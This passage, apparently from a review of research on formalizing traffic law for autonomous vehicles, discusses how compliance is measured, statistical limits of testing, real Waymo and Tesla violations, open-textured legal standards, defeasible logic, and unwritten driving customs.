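Figures for the same rule may differ even within one paper. The 10.1% for following distance comes from the per-rule scores, but in the experiment that left out one rule at a time, the version trained with all three rules has a violation rate of 5.9%. Its steering error also differs, so it may come from a separate training run, or the two rates may have different denominators.

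Counting time steps instead of trips can also make a policy look more compliant. Suppose a policy keeps a rule in 99.9% of time steps, at ten steps per second. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps, so the policy breaks the rule in six of them on average. If every such drive contains one 0.6-second lapse, the compliance rate is 99.9% per time step but 0% per trip.

### Testing a policy with its own training formula

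A policy that scores well on the formula it was trained on has learned that formula, but it may not have learned the legal rule. For example, if the ego vehicle and the car ahead both travel at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, the safe distance is 9 m with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 30 m with a reaction time of one second. Researchers have used both reaction times. A policy that settles at a gap of 10 m complies in 100% of time steps under the first version of the rule and in 0% under the second.

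Dagda and colleagues used the same checks and scene labels for both the reward and the test. The CARLA simulator records the true state of the scene, so they could have scored the model against that record instead of the shared labels. Doing so would have exposed labeling mistakes.

The violation count for Krasowski and Althoff's ship agent has a similar limitation. The agent's mask enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so a count of zero confirms that the software works as designed. The count would still be zero if the formulas misrepresented maritime law.

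For an independent check, a second team that had not seen the reward would formalize the rules again from the legal text, choosing its own predicates and thresholds. It would then judge whole drives, using the simulator's true state or separate sensors to reconstruct the scene. Lawyers could examine the drives on which the two formalizations disagree.

Glatzki's map-based test drives came fairly close to this. So did Jian and colleagues at the Chinese competition, where they used a monitor separate from the driving systems it evaluated. A partial check that takes much less work is to rescore the same drives with other plausible parameter values and report how much the result changes.

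### How many tests, and which ones

Krasowski and Althoff observed no violations by their masked agents in 49 encounters taken from recorded ship traffic. Without a proof, how much would that show? If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

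Zero violations in 49 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true violation rate of up to 5.9%. The 600 constructed test encounters lower this bound to 0.5%, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a violation.

The trials also have to be independent. Krasowski and Althoff ran ten trained agents through each of 49 recorded encounters, so their 490 voyages cover only 49 different situations. If the agents share a weakness that appears in one encounter in 30, running more agents through the same 49 won't help much in finding it.

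A proof can remove the need to estimate a bound on the violation rate from tests. If Krasowski and Althoff's proof for the formalized encounter rules is correct and its assumptions hold, the violation rate is zero. Tests can still find programming errors and false assumptions.

The bound still matters for anything the proof doesn't cover, such as collisions. The absence of collisions in the 49 encounters is compatible with a collision rate of up to 6%. It is also weak evidence that the mask helped, since the agents without a mask collided in only 0.41% of these voyages (two of 490). Situations outside the proof's assumptions, such as an encounter with a third ship, would need new tests or an extended proof.

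The choice of test situations can even change which agent appears more compliant. The agent with a rule reward committed fewer violations per voyage than the baseline agent in the constructed encounters (2.24 against 2.65), but slightly more in the recorded ones (0.82 against 0.75).

A large test set can also contain few relevant cases. Dagda and colleagues used about 3,600 images, but the following-distance rule may have applied in only 158 of them. Their scores for that rule, given to four decimal places, match 20 violations in 158 frames before reinforcement learning and 16 after it. If those are the actual counts, the improvement from 87.3% to 89.9% is a difference of four frames. The violation rate for this rule also fluctuated between 8% and 16% during training, with no clear trend, so stopping at a different point might have erased the gain.

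### Perception and progress

A policy that applies a rule correctly can still break it if it perceives the scene incorrectly. Suppose a vision system misses 5% of the pedestrians waiting to cross, so the policy yields only to the other 95%. The true compliance rate is 95%, but a checker that uses the same vision system also misses those pedestrians and reports 100%. Krasowski and Althoff's result relies on exact positions, so it doesn't account for such errors.

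Better compliance can also mean less progress. In the maritime experiment by Müller and colleagues, agents trained on deliberately difficult encounters broke fewer rules than those trained on random encounters, but reached their goals much less often.

One remedy is to count a trip as a success only if it reaches the destination without a violation, as Smirnova and colleagues did for traffic signs. For the ships, this score would reverse the order. The agents trained on difficult encounters would score at most 47%, because they reached the goal no more often than that. If each voyage received one compliance verdict, at most 21.7% of the other agents' voyages broke a rule and 24.9% missed the goal, so those agents would score at least 53%. A developer might still prefer the more compliant agents, but their higher compliance rate alone doesn't make them better.

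### How often human drivers break the formulas

No compliance figure means much without a comparison, and the obvious one is with human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues give the share of recorded vehicles that kept each of their interstate rules throughout a recording of several seconds:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| No abrupt braking without reason | 94.9% |
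| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| No stopping; no reversing or U-turns; emergency lane | 100% (situations never arose) |
| All of the above | 36.6% |

Some of these figures depend more on the formula than on how the drivers behave. The rule against impeding traffic allows any speed less than 54 km/h below the expected speed. On an empty road without a speed limit, the expected speed is about 132 km/h, so a car doing 80 km/h complies, as would almost any driver.

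The safe-distance figure is harder to interpret. With Maierhofer and colleagues' parameters, a car following another needs a gap of only about 11 m when both are travelling at a steady 108 km/h, but 62 m when it is travelling at 144 km/h and the car ahead at 90 km/h. A driver who closes in before pulling out to overtake can easily break the rule for a moment. Some of the 37% who failed may therefore have been about to change lanes, while others were tailgating, and the percentage doesn't separate the two.

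The last row shows that 36.6% of vehicles kept all the rules. If violations of the different rules had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 46%. It is close to 34.7%, the lowest value the other rows allow, so hardly any vehicle broke more than one rule. The rules' definitions may partly explain this. The speed rule limits trucks to 80 km/h, so trucks may account for many of the speeding violations and cars for many of the distance violations. The braking rule also doesn't apply to a driver who has already lost the safe distance, so tailgaters had fewer chances to break it.

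A policy's score can't be compared directly with these numbers, because the formulas, roads and denominators all differ. The fine-tuned model of Dagda and colleagues kept its distance in 89.9% of applicable frames, which looks far better than the figure of 62.9% of vehicles. But Esterle and colleagues found German drivers too close only about 8% of the time, even with a stricter reaction time, and by that measure the model looks no better than a person. A fair comparison would apply the same checker to the policy and to human drivers in the same scenes.

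### Violations on public roads

Official findings on deployed vehicles are mostly lists of incidents, and the best-documented series concerns school buses. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed a school bus with its stop arm out. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

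Waymo updated its software by mid-November and filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles with the defect stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. A compliance check that tested only whether the vehicle stopped would have missed this, because the vehicle must also stay stopped until the signals end.

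The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. However, there may be fewer citations than violations, and the period includes the summer vacation.

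A vehicle can break a rule that its software takes into account. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one such incident. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In a simulator that supplies the correct answer, the same software might well have scored 100% for compliance.

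Tesla's systems differ in that a human driver must supervise them. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas equipped with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. A Xinhua report republished by 新浪汽车 as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights, with 14 crashes and 23 people injured. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. Readers cannot infer from a single crash how often such cars run stop signs.

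None of these counts can be compared with a simulator's compliance rate, mainly because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met. Miles driven are a poor substitute, since many of them were in other cities and most were nowhere near a stopped bus. According to NHTSA, Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate they would drive 30 million miles in fifteen weeks of school, or 1.5 million for each of the 20 incidents that the Austin school district had counted by December. Those 20 incidents would mean that the cars illegally passed a tenth of the stopped buses they met in Austin if they met 200, but only one in a thousand if they met 20,000.

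The numerator is uncertain too. The press reported 19 incidents in November 2025, the district counted 20 in December, and the NTSB mentions two more in January 2026. The bus in the January 12 incident had cameras that record passing vehicles, but a car that rolls through a stop sign on an empty street may go unreported. Research tests also differ from ordinary traffic because researchers often choose scenes to provoke violations, which ordinary traffic rarely does. Incident counts don't show whether the software represents a rule as a formula, so they can't be used to tell whether published methods would have done better.

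### The main results side by side

The table gives the denominator of each compliance figure. It does not rank the studies, because they differ in their rules, scenes and ways of counting.

| Study | Rules | Setting | Compliance | Cost in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagda and colleagues | Three Highway Code checks | About 3,600 simulator images; the model never drove | 97.6% of applicable checks | Not measured; more braking than with two other training algorithms |
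| Li, Patel and Büskens | Keep right; safe lane change | Simulated road | Keep-right rule kept in over 85% of time steps in every run | Reward had no term for progress |
| Zhang and colleagues | Collisions, road departure, speeding, steering; no traffic code | CARLA simulator | Collision rate 0.143, against 0.262 without the formulas | About 8% of routes completed, against about 1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Three German interstate rules | 100 recorded highway scenarios | No rate reported | No rate reported |
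| Müller and colleagues | Collision rules for ships | 10,000 random simulated encounters | 89–90% where a rule applied | Goal reached in 44–47%, against 75.1% |
| Bouton and colleagues | No collision before completing a turn | 10,000 simulated turns | No collisions | 28 time steps per turn, against 22 |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Collision rules for ships | 600 constructed and 49 recorded encounters, simulated | No violations | Goal reached in 86.3% (constructed) and 78.2% (recorded), against 90.7% and 84.7% with a rule reward |
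| Lin and colleagues (SanDRA) | Safe distance, braking, speed limit | 30 runs in dense simulated traffic | All three kept in 20.9 of 30 steps | 70 m traveled, against 89 m with collision checks only |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Collisions, lane, road edge | 1,000 simulated blocked lanes | No overall rate reported | Some drives failed, mostly by returning to the lane too early |
| Smirnova and colleagues | 34 traffic signs | Simulated scenes designed to provoke violations | 72.3% of trials kept the rule and arrived (imitation planner given the signs) | Included in the score |

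## Rules that call for judgement, and gaps in the law

Some of the most important traffic duties are hard to formalize because the legal text uses words like "suitable", "reasonable" or "unavoidable" and leaves drivers, and later judges, to decide what they mean in a particular case. In other situations, the law gives no answer or imposes two duties that a driver cannot fulfill at the same time.

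### Open texture

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the first problem *open texture*. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it also excludes an electric toy car, because its makers never weighed the quiet of the park against a child's pleasure in such a toy. Someone has to make that choice when the case arises. More careful drafting can't remove the problem, since legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances and so haven't decided what they would want in each.

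Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the plain cases could be uncertain. Schauer (2008) recounts his example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could know whether the ban on vehicles covered it without asking what the ban was for. If Fuller was right, a predicate could classify every vehicle correctly and still produce the wrong legal result.

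Open texture differs from vagueness. "Wet road" is vague because wetness comes in degrees, but an engineer can set a threshold depth of water, after which the only remaining doubt is measurement error. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes Simon Blackburn's definition of open texture, which says that however tightly we define an expression, there may be cases where there is no right answer as to whether it applies. If a formula defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, and somebody crosses the road with one foot on a scooter, a better sensor won't settle whether the car must give way. A gap in the law is a separate problem, because the words can be clear and still provide no rule for the situation.

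Much of traffic law causes little trouble of this kind. Hart points out that it doesn't matter which side of the road a rule prescribes, as long as there is one rule that everyone can identify. Where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule, the law can set a standard such as "due care", which people apply themselves, subject to correction by a court. Due care means taking precautions against serious harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping, looking and listening is usually a very small burden, but Hart notes that it may be a great one if the driver is taking someone who is bleeding to death to a hospital. Rules that depend on such standards are also commonly called open-textured.

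### Too fast, too slow and careful enough

Section 3 of the StVO contains several of these standards. The version reproduced by Grüne Fraktion NRW (2024), the Green group in a German state parliament, requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, to their own abilities, and to the vehicle and its load. The list begins with "in particular", so other circumstances can count too.

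Parts of the section are easier to compute. The text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz requires drivers to be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see. If fog, snow or rain reduces visibility below 50 m, they may not exceed 50 km/h, and must drive more slowly if conditions call for it. If a driver can see 45 m on a snowy road, reacts in one second and can brake at only 2 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h would take 62 m, so the driver must slow to about 42 km/h. A formula can calculate this speed if the vehicle's braking ability on the snow is known.

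The duty toward children, older people and people who need help is harder to formalize. Drivers must behave so that they *rule out* any danger to them, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. Taken literally, this is extremely strict. A child standing 2 m from the lane who can run at 4 m/s could be in it within half a second. To stop by then, a car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s² would have to pass at about 6 km/h. Few drivers slow down that much for every child on a sidewalk, and a formula would need a criterion for which children require it.

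The general duty in Section 1 is even broader. The petitions committee of the Bundestag summarizes it as a duty not to harm or endanger anyone, or hinder or bother others more than is unavoidable. The committee also cites a rule for drivers of slower vehicles. If several vehicles immediately behind can't otherwise overtake, the driver must slow down at a "suitable place", or wait if necessary. A developer could define "several" as three, but whether a place is suitable depends on the width of the road, the view ahead and what is parked there.

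Section 3 also forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that it impedes traffic. Like the upper limit on speed, this lower limit depends on judgment. Developers therefore cannot comply simply by choosing a speed so low that no court could call it too fast.

### Dutch traffic law as a test case

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* uses Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law to introduce the difficulty of making vehicles obey the law. Prakken considered five features of law that have long been hard to capture in computer models of legal reasoning: exceptions, conflicting rules, open or vague terms, changes in the law, and the need for common sense.

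Changes to the law were the smallest problem, because Dutch traffic legislation was modest in size and fairly stable. Conflicts between rules were also mostly manageable, because the code ranks many of them. Traffic lights take priority over right-of-way signs, temporary signs over permanent ones, and an official's instructions over both lights and signs. Where two speed limits conflict, the lower applies.

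Open terms were less common than in other areas of law, but some appeared in important rules. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken reads as whatever is reasonable in the traffic. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping isn't reasonably possible. A general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic covers dangerous behavior that no specific rule forbids, and overrides specific rules when following them would be dangerous. Translating any specific rule fully therefore requires knowing when the general ban overrides it.

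The hardest rules were those that call for common sense. The Dutch traffic code forbids cutting through a funeral procession and requires drivers to give way to people who have difficulty walking, so a vehicle has to recognize both. Liability law demands even more, because the owner of a motor vehicle must pay for harm to pedestrians and cyclists except in cases of force majeure, which Dutch courts seldom accept. Drivers are expected to anticipate other people's mistakes, and one court remarked that cyclists without lights were not unusual in Amsterdam. A planner that assumes everyone else obeys the rules would not meet this standard.

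Prakken then compared three ways to build a law-abiding car:

- *Regimentation* means designing the car so that it can't misbehave and verifying this in advance. Its weakness is that nobody can predict every situation an autonomous car will meet.
- *Reasoning* means giving the car a formal version of the law to apply as it drives. Logic copes well with conditions, exceptions and priorities, but it can't interpret an open term or notice that a new situation needs a new exception.
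- *Training* means letting the car learn lawful behavior from many examples. It offers no guarantee, so developers have to test the result. Prakken considered it possibly more realistic for systems of limited scope, and thought it mattered less that a learned policy can't explain itself, since a log of its actions might be enough for a court.

A safety layer combines the first two because it guarantees compliance with its formulas by checking each action on the road. Rule rewards belong to the third.

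Prakken concluded that all three approaches need a formal version of the law. Whether an action is lawful often depends on which of several rules takes priority, so testers can't simply match each behavior to one article. He doubted that a car could reason from court decisions. Existing programs for this were mostly designed to help lawyers argue opposing sides, and Dutch decisions on traffic accidents were too varied to yield reliable advice or good training data for a statistical model.

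He preferred that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, agree on standards for how vehicles should behave. A car wouldn't need to understand the full meaning of an open term, only to follow a policy that satisfies it. This works when being cautious has few drawbacks. For example, Dutch drivers may sound the horn only to avert danger, and a car that uses it only when a crash is imminent will comply.

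Caution works less well for speed, as one of Prakken's examples shows. Google had capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, for safety. California police stopped one that was driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it. State law forbids impeding the normal and reasonable movement of traffic unless the low speed is "necessary for safe operation". Staying well below the speed limit therefore brought the car into conflict with the rule against impeding traffic.

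### Fixing a number, dropping an exception, leaving the rule out

Engineers who need a working formula usually replace the judgement with something simpler. The Highway Code advises drivers to suit their speed to the conditions. Dagda and colleagues represented this advice as the lowest of four speed limits, including one for weather and one for visibility. They describe the equations as their own numerical interpretation of the Code.

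Taking the lowest limit ignores how conditions combine. Suppose visibility is 50 m and the reaction time is one second. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road can stop within 50 m from 77 km/h. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from 59 km/h or less. If the designer set the visibility limit at 77 km/h assuming a dry road, and the wet-weather limit at 100 km/h assuming a clear view, the lower limit is 77 km/h. A car driving at that speed on the wet road passes the check but needs 79 m to stop. The rule for following distance has a similar weakness because it uses only the largest factor. If rain calls for twice the distance and a heavy load for 1.5 times, the car keeps only twice the distance when both apply.

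Missing data can also affect how a rule is formalized. Huang and colleagues' version of the German ban on driving faster than traffic to the left is stricter than the law because their recordings lacked the ramps and lane markings that some exceptions refer to. On an acceleration lane, a policy trained with this version could slow down behind traffic that the law allows it to pass.

Other rules are left out altogether. Krasowski and Althoff formalized a maritime rule on safe speed as staying below a maximum speed, but omitted it from the rulebook because their simulated ship couldn't exceed that speed. The ship's record of zero violations therefore doesn't show whether its speed was safe, since travelling at full speed through thick fog wouldn't count as a violation.

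### Rules that yield to other rules

Exceptions are easier to formalize than open terms, provided somebody has listed them. One approach is *defeasible logic*, in which a conclusion holds only until a stronger rule defeats it. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never cancel one. Prakken illustrates the difference with three Dutch rules, here slightly simplified:

1. On a public road, a driver must use the rightmost lane.
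2. In a traffic jam on a motorway, a driver need not use the rightmost lane.
3. A driver must do what an authorized official indicates.

Rule 2 defeats rule 1 because it is more specific, and rule 3 defeats both because the code gives officials priority. If the only known fact is that the car is on a public road, it must keep right. In a motorway jam, that duty no longer applies. If a police officer then waves the car into the right lane, the duty returns. The programmer adds each rule without rewriting the others, and the priorities determine the result. Software can also convert the set into ordinary rules with each exception written out, which suits the formulas used in rewards and safety layers.

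*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a test of this approach by Bhuiyan, who encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a defeasible logic with obligations and permissions. In simulated scenarios, the system had to decide whether overtaking was safe, and its answers were checked against experts' interpretations of the scenarios. The logic could use only the information in a separate description of the traffic.

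Temporal logic can handle exceptions too. Manas and Paschke (2022), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish an exception, where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation. They arrange each formula as a tree, with predicates as the leaves and logical operators as the branching points, so that a new exception becomes a new branch. Their main example is a car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it. In shortened form, the rule is

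$$G\big((\text{at intersection} \wedge \text{red light}) \rightarrow (\text{stopped at line} \vee (\text{priority vehicle behind} \wedge \text{crossing line}))\big)$$

"Stopped at line" means within 1 m of the line and no faster than 0.1 m/s. The part after the "or" is the exception, which permits the car to cross the line but doesn't require it to, so a car that stays put also satisfies the formula. Manas and Paschke nevertheless treat staying put as a violation, because the car must make way. They would need another formula to express that duty, such as one requiring the car to clear the lane within a few seconds if it can do so safely.

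They also left out, for brevity, a check for flashing lights or a siren. Without this check, the formalized rule would allow a car to run a red light when the ambulance behind it is returning empty to its station.

Manas and Paschke used traffic scenes from the CommonRoad collection to test two exceptions, making way for a priority vehicle and stopping for a pedestrian despite a green light. For each exception, they used one scene in which the car followed it and one that they had edited by hand so that the car didn't. Such a small test can show that the monitor runs, but not how often it would misjudge real traffic. They also assumed that the car recognized every exceptional situation correctly. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, so they suggest running the check only when something like a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

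Both approaches determine which rule prevails once the facts and priorities are known. People must still decide whether a list of exceptions is complete and what counts as a traffic jam, which two German formalizations define very differently.

### Where the law has no answer

The maritime rules work for two ships but can conflict when there are three. Krasowski and Althoff explain that a ship may then have to hold its course for one vessel and turn to avoid another. Every available action breaks a rule, and the regulations don't specify which duty takes priority, so no interpretation of a single word can resolve the conflict. A safety layer that enforced both duties would have no permitted action left. A developer could rank the duties in a rulebook, but would have to invent the ranking. In earlier work, Krasowski and Althoff noted that regulators need to resolve this problem before autonomous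 ships can enter commercial service.

Even with only two ships, the researchers had to fill gaps in the regulations. They chose the emergency maneuvers themselves, because the regulations don't define one that minimizes risk. They also had to define when the emergency was over. For that, the other ship must be behind, moving away and farther off than a set distance. The printed formula reverses the last condition, requiring the ships to be closer than that distance. This is probably a misprint, but a reader can't correct it by consulting the regulations, which don't include such a distance.

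The rules on overtaking at sea require the overtaking ship to keep clear but don't specify on which side to pass, so Krasowski and Althoff based the choice on the two ships' headings.

Courts sometimes close such gaps. Dutch law gave certain drivers priority at junctions, but also required anyone making a special maneuver, such as reversing or changing lanes, to give way to all other traffic. The code did not rank these duties, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the rule on special maneuvers prevails. The German rule on zipper merging conflicts in a similar way with the right of way on the main carriageway.

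### Can the thresholds follow the courts?

Supporters of formalization can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a threshold is a parameter, so engineers can change it, take its value from court decisions and publish it for others to inspect.

Court decisions help less than this suggests, because judges generally decide only the case before them, while a threshold has to cover every case. Austria has a ban on slow driving similar to Germany's. In OGH (1977), its supreme court considered a driver who had gradually slowed to walking pace without a compelling reason, briefly forcing a single car behind to slow down too. The court held that this was not yet a violation, which would require an appreciable and longer obstruction. A programmer learns from this that briefly delaying one car is not enough, but not how many cars or seconds would be. Another Austrian decision,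 published by JUSLINE, left open whether 40–45 km/h counted as driving slowly at all, because the driver's speed had suited the road conditions.

Driving software may not reflect even a clear court ruling. In interviews for the FHWA, people who draft and administer US traffic law pointed out that court decisions don't always lead to changes in the statute, and that it was unclear how a database of regulations would capture them. Standards of "reasonableness" appear throughout these laws, and developers worried about how much the rules vary from state to state. A value based on a court ruling in one state might therefore be wrong in another.

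A threshold can also differ from the legal limit. Manas and colleagues report that one research group allowed vehicles to exceed speed limits by 5% to match how the limits are enforced. With that tolerance, driving at 104 km/h counts as compliant where the limit is 100 km/h. Readers can check the tolerance, but anyone who sees only the compliance rate would not know that it counts some speeding as compliant.

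How easily a threshold can be changed depends on where it is used. A safety layer applies a new value at its next check. A policy trained with the old value in its reward has to be retrained, or it will keep driving by that value. Until then, a safety layer with a stricter value would often have to overrule the policy, which can then perform badly, as happened with the ships that received a mask only after training.

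The strongest part of the reply is that people can inspect the formulas. Anyone who reads them can see that the red-light formula permits crossing without requiring it, and that the speed rule takes the lowest of four limits. Nobody could find either fault by looking at a network's weights. But the reader has to know what the law demands and think of the situation in which the formula fails. Hart warned that fixing a term's meaning in advance settles future cases "in the dark". Engineers can correct a number after an unforeseen case arises, but the first car to meet that case will act on the old number.

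## Driving customs that no statute states

A *driving custom* is an expectation that drivers share even though it is absent from the statutes or differs from them. According to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of research on how automated cars and people deal with one another, such social norms usually govern close interactions because traffic rules don't always specify what to do.

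Some customs fill gaps in the law. When cars reach a four-way stop from all four directions at the same moment, each has another car on its right, so the rule of giving way to the right doesn't determine who goes first. The drivers sort it out by waving or edging forward. Taking turns where two lanes merge is also a custom in places whose law doesn't mention it, but Germany's StVO requires this zipper merge.

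Driving customs vary from place to place, partly because road layouts differ. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, contrasts San Francisco's four-way stops with the roundabouts more common in Europe. He calls the four-way stop a subtle cooperative dance over who arrived first.

Other customs conflict with the law. The reporter Katherine Bindley explained in an NPR interview that when two cars tie at a four-way stop, the more assertive driver, who is not always the one on the right, usually goes first (WUKY, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025). Many drivers also roll through stop signs (the "California stop") or keep pace with speeding traffic.

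Customs matter to a compliant policy because other road users rely on them to predict what a car will do. Most right-of-way formulas specify only when a car must not go. A policy can therefore satisfy them by waiting even when other drivers expect it to move, which confuses those drivers.

### Automated cars on film

Brown has studied such misunderstandings for about a decade, mostly from video. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), an early study by Brown and Eric Laurier, used public recordings of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to examine how drivers communicate through the movement of their cars. In a later study, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed inside automated cars by people testing them.

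The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips, in which a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the sidewalk.

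A formula that required the car to stop for pedestrians would have counted those 11 seconds as compliance. The family first declined the car's offer to let them cross, then accepted it after the long wait, but the car responded to neither signal.

In more recent filming in the United States, Brown found that automated cars often take a long time to set off from a four-way stop. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and then stop again. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses and filmed how people reacted when a bus halted suddenly in front of them. Pelikan argues that "stopping is not always the safe option", because a vehicle that shows uncertainty by stopping can create new problems.

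These studies explain how encounters go wrong but not how often they do, because the researchers looked for moments of trouble and YouTube users choose which drives to upload.

### Struck from behind

If automated cars stop where people don't expect them to, other drivers might run into them more often. The earliest crash reports fit this. *Autonomous Vehicles* examined twelve low-speed crashes near junctions and found the automated car at fault in only one, in which it had wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way. In most of the others, the other driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers tests from September 2014 to March 2017, the most common crash was a conventional car hitting an automated one from behind. These crashes were twice as frequent as rear-end crashes between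 conventional cars, apparently as a share of all crashes.

But a large share of crashes doesn't mean a high rate per mile. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. They counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall, rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

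Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are rear-ended in 20 of them. At Waymo's rates, driverless cars would have 32 crashes over the same distance and be rear-ended in 12. They would be rear-ended less often than human drivers, but those crashes would make up 38% of their total, compared with 20% for humans.

The same reasoning helps interpret a result from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers all US operators of driverless cars but has no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a similar imbalance (60 to 9), mainly because Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead.

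Unexpected braking could still cause some of these crashes. Jang finds no sign of this, since automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. The test is weak, because a car that brakes abruptly may be hit while it is still moving.

In other types of crash, automated cars were stationary much more often than human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. This is consistent with the filmed hesitations, but also with robotaxis waiting at the curb for passengers. The share would also be higher if automated cars seldom caused sideswipes while moving.

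The results may also differ between cities. ScienceBlog reports that another analysis of Waymo's crashes, through January 2025, found a slight increase in being struck from behind in Phoenix.

### How a policy could acquire customs

A developer could write customs as rules and rank them below every statute in a rulebook. Under strict priority, the customs would then affect only the choices that the law leaves open. For example, "take your turn within two seconds" could get a car moving at a four-way stop, but "keep pace with traffic" could never make it exceed the speed limit.

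Before a custom can be formalized, someone has to notice it and state it precisely, and Brown points out that drivers take most customs for granted. Measurements can help set numerical values. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, derived typical parameters of human driving from a large database of everyday trips.

A fixed number can also fail when two cars use it. If both wait exactly two seconds at a four-way stop, they start together, stop for each other, and start together again two seconds later. People avoid this by watching for small movements, so a useful rule would have to depend on what the other car does.

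Imitation lets a car follow a custom without anyone writing it down as a rule. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed a car that copies the human drivers around it when they all behave the same way. If every other car pulls over for an ambulance, this car does too, even if its software has no rule about ambulances. In a user study, people were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make.

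Copying nearby cars could help with local practices that a developer has missed. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes how California's highway police sometimes weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to the state, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A Waymo car tried to drive past. If it had copied the cars around it, it would probably have slowed down too.

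The main danger of imitation is that it learns unlawful customs along with lawful ones. Nearby drivers who all exceed the limit by 10 mph behave just as consistently as drivers who all pull over for an ambulance. Recordings such as highD contain the same unlawful habits.

Imitation can also average different customs into behavior that no driver shows. If half the drivers in a dataset stop fully at a stop sign and half cross the line at 8 km/h, a policy trained to minimize the average squared difference from their speeds would cross at 4 km/h, which breaks the law and matches neither group. A safety layer could block unlawful behavior that a policy has copied, but adding one after training can impair the policy.

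The remaining option is to let the policy learn by trial and error among simulated drivers. If it loses time when it waits too long and has near misses when it pushes in, it may learn when to go without anyone defining a custom. What it learns depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If they always give way, the policy will learn to push in, and real drivers may not give way.

Huang, Zhang and Peng suggest using their measurements to make simulated drivers more realistic, but realistic drivers also speed. A policy trained among them would learn to keep pace unless the reward penalized speeding heavily enough. Using copies of the policy as the other drivers removes that influence, but the copies might develop a convention, such as letting the car on the left go first, that works in the simulator but not with human drivers.

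### Tesla's rolling stop

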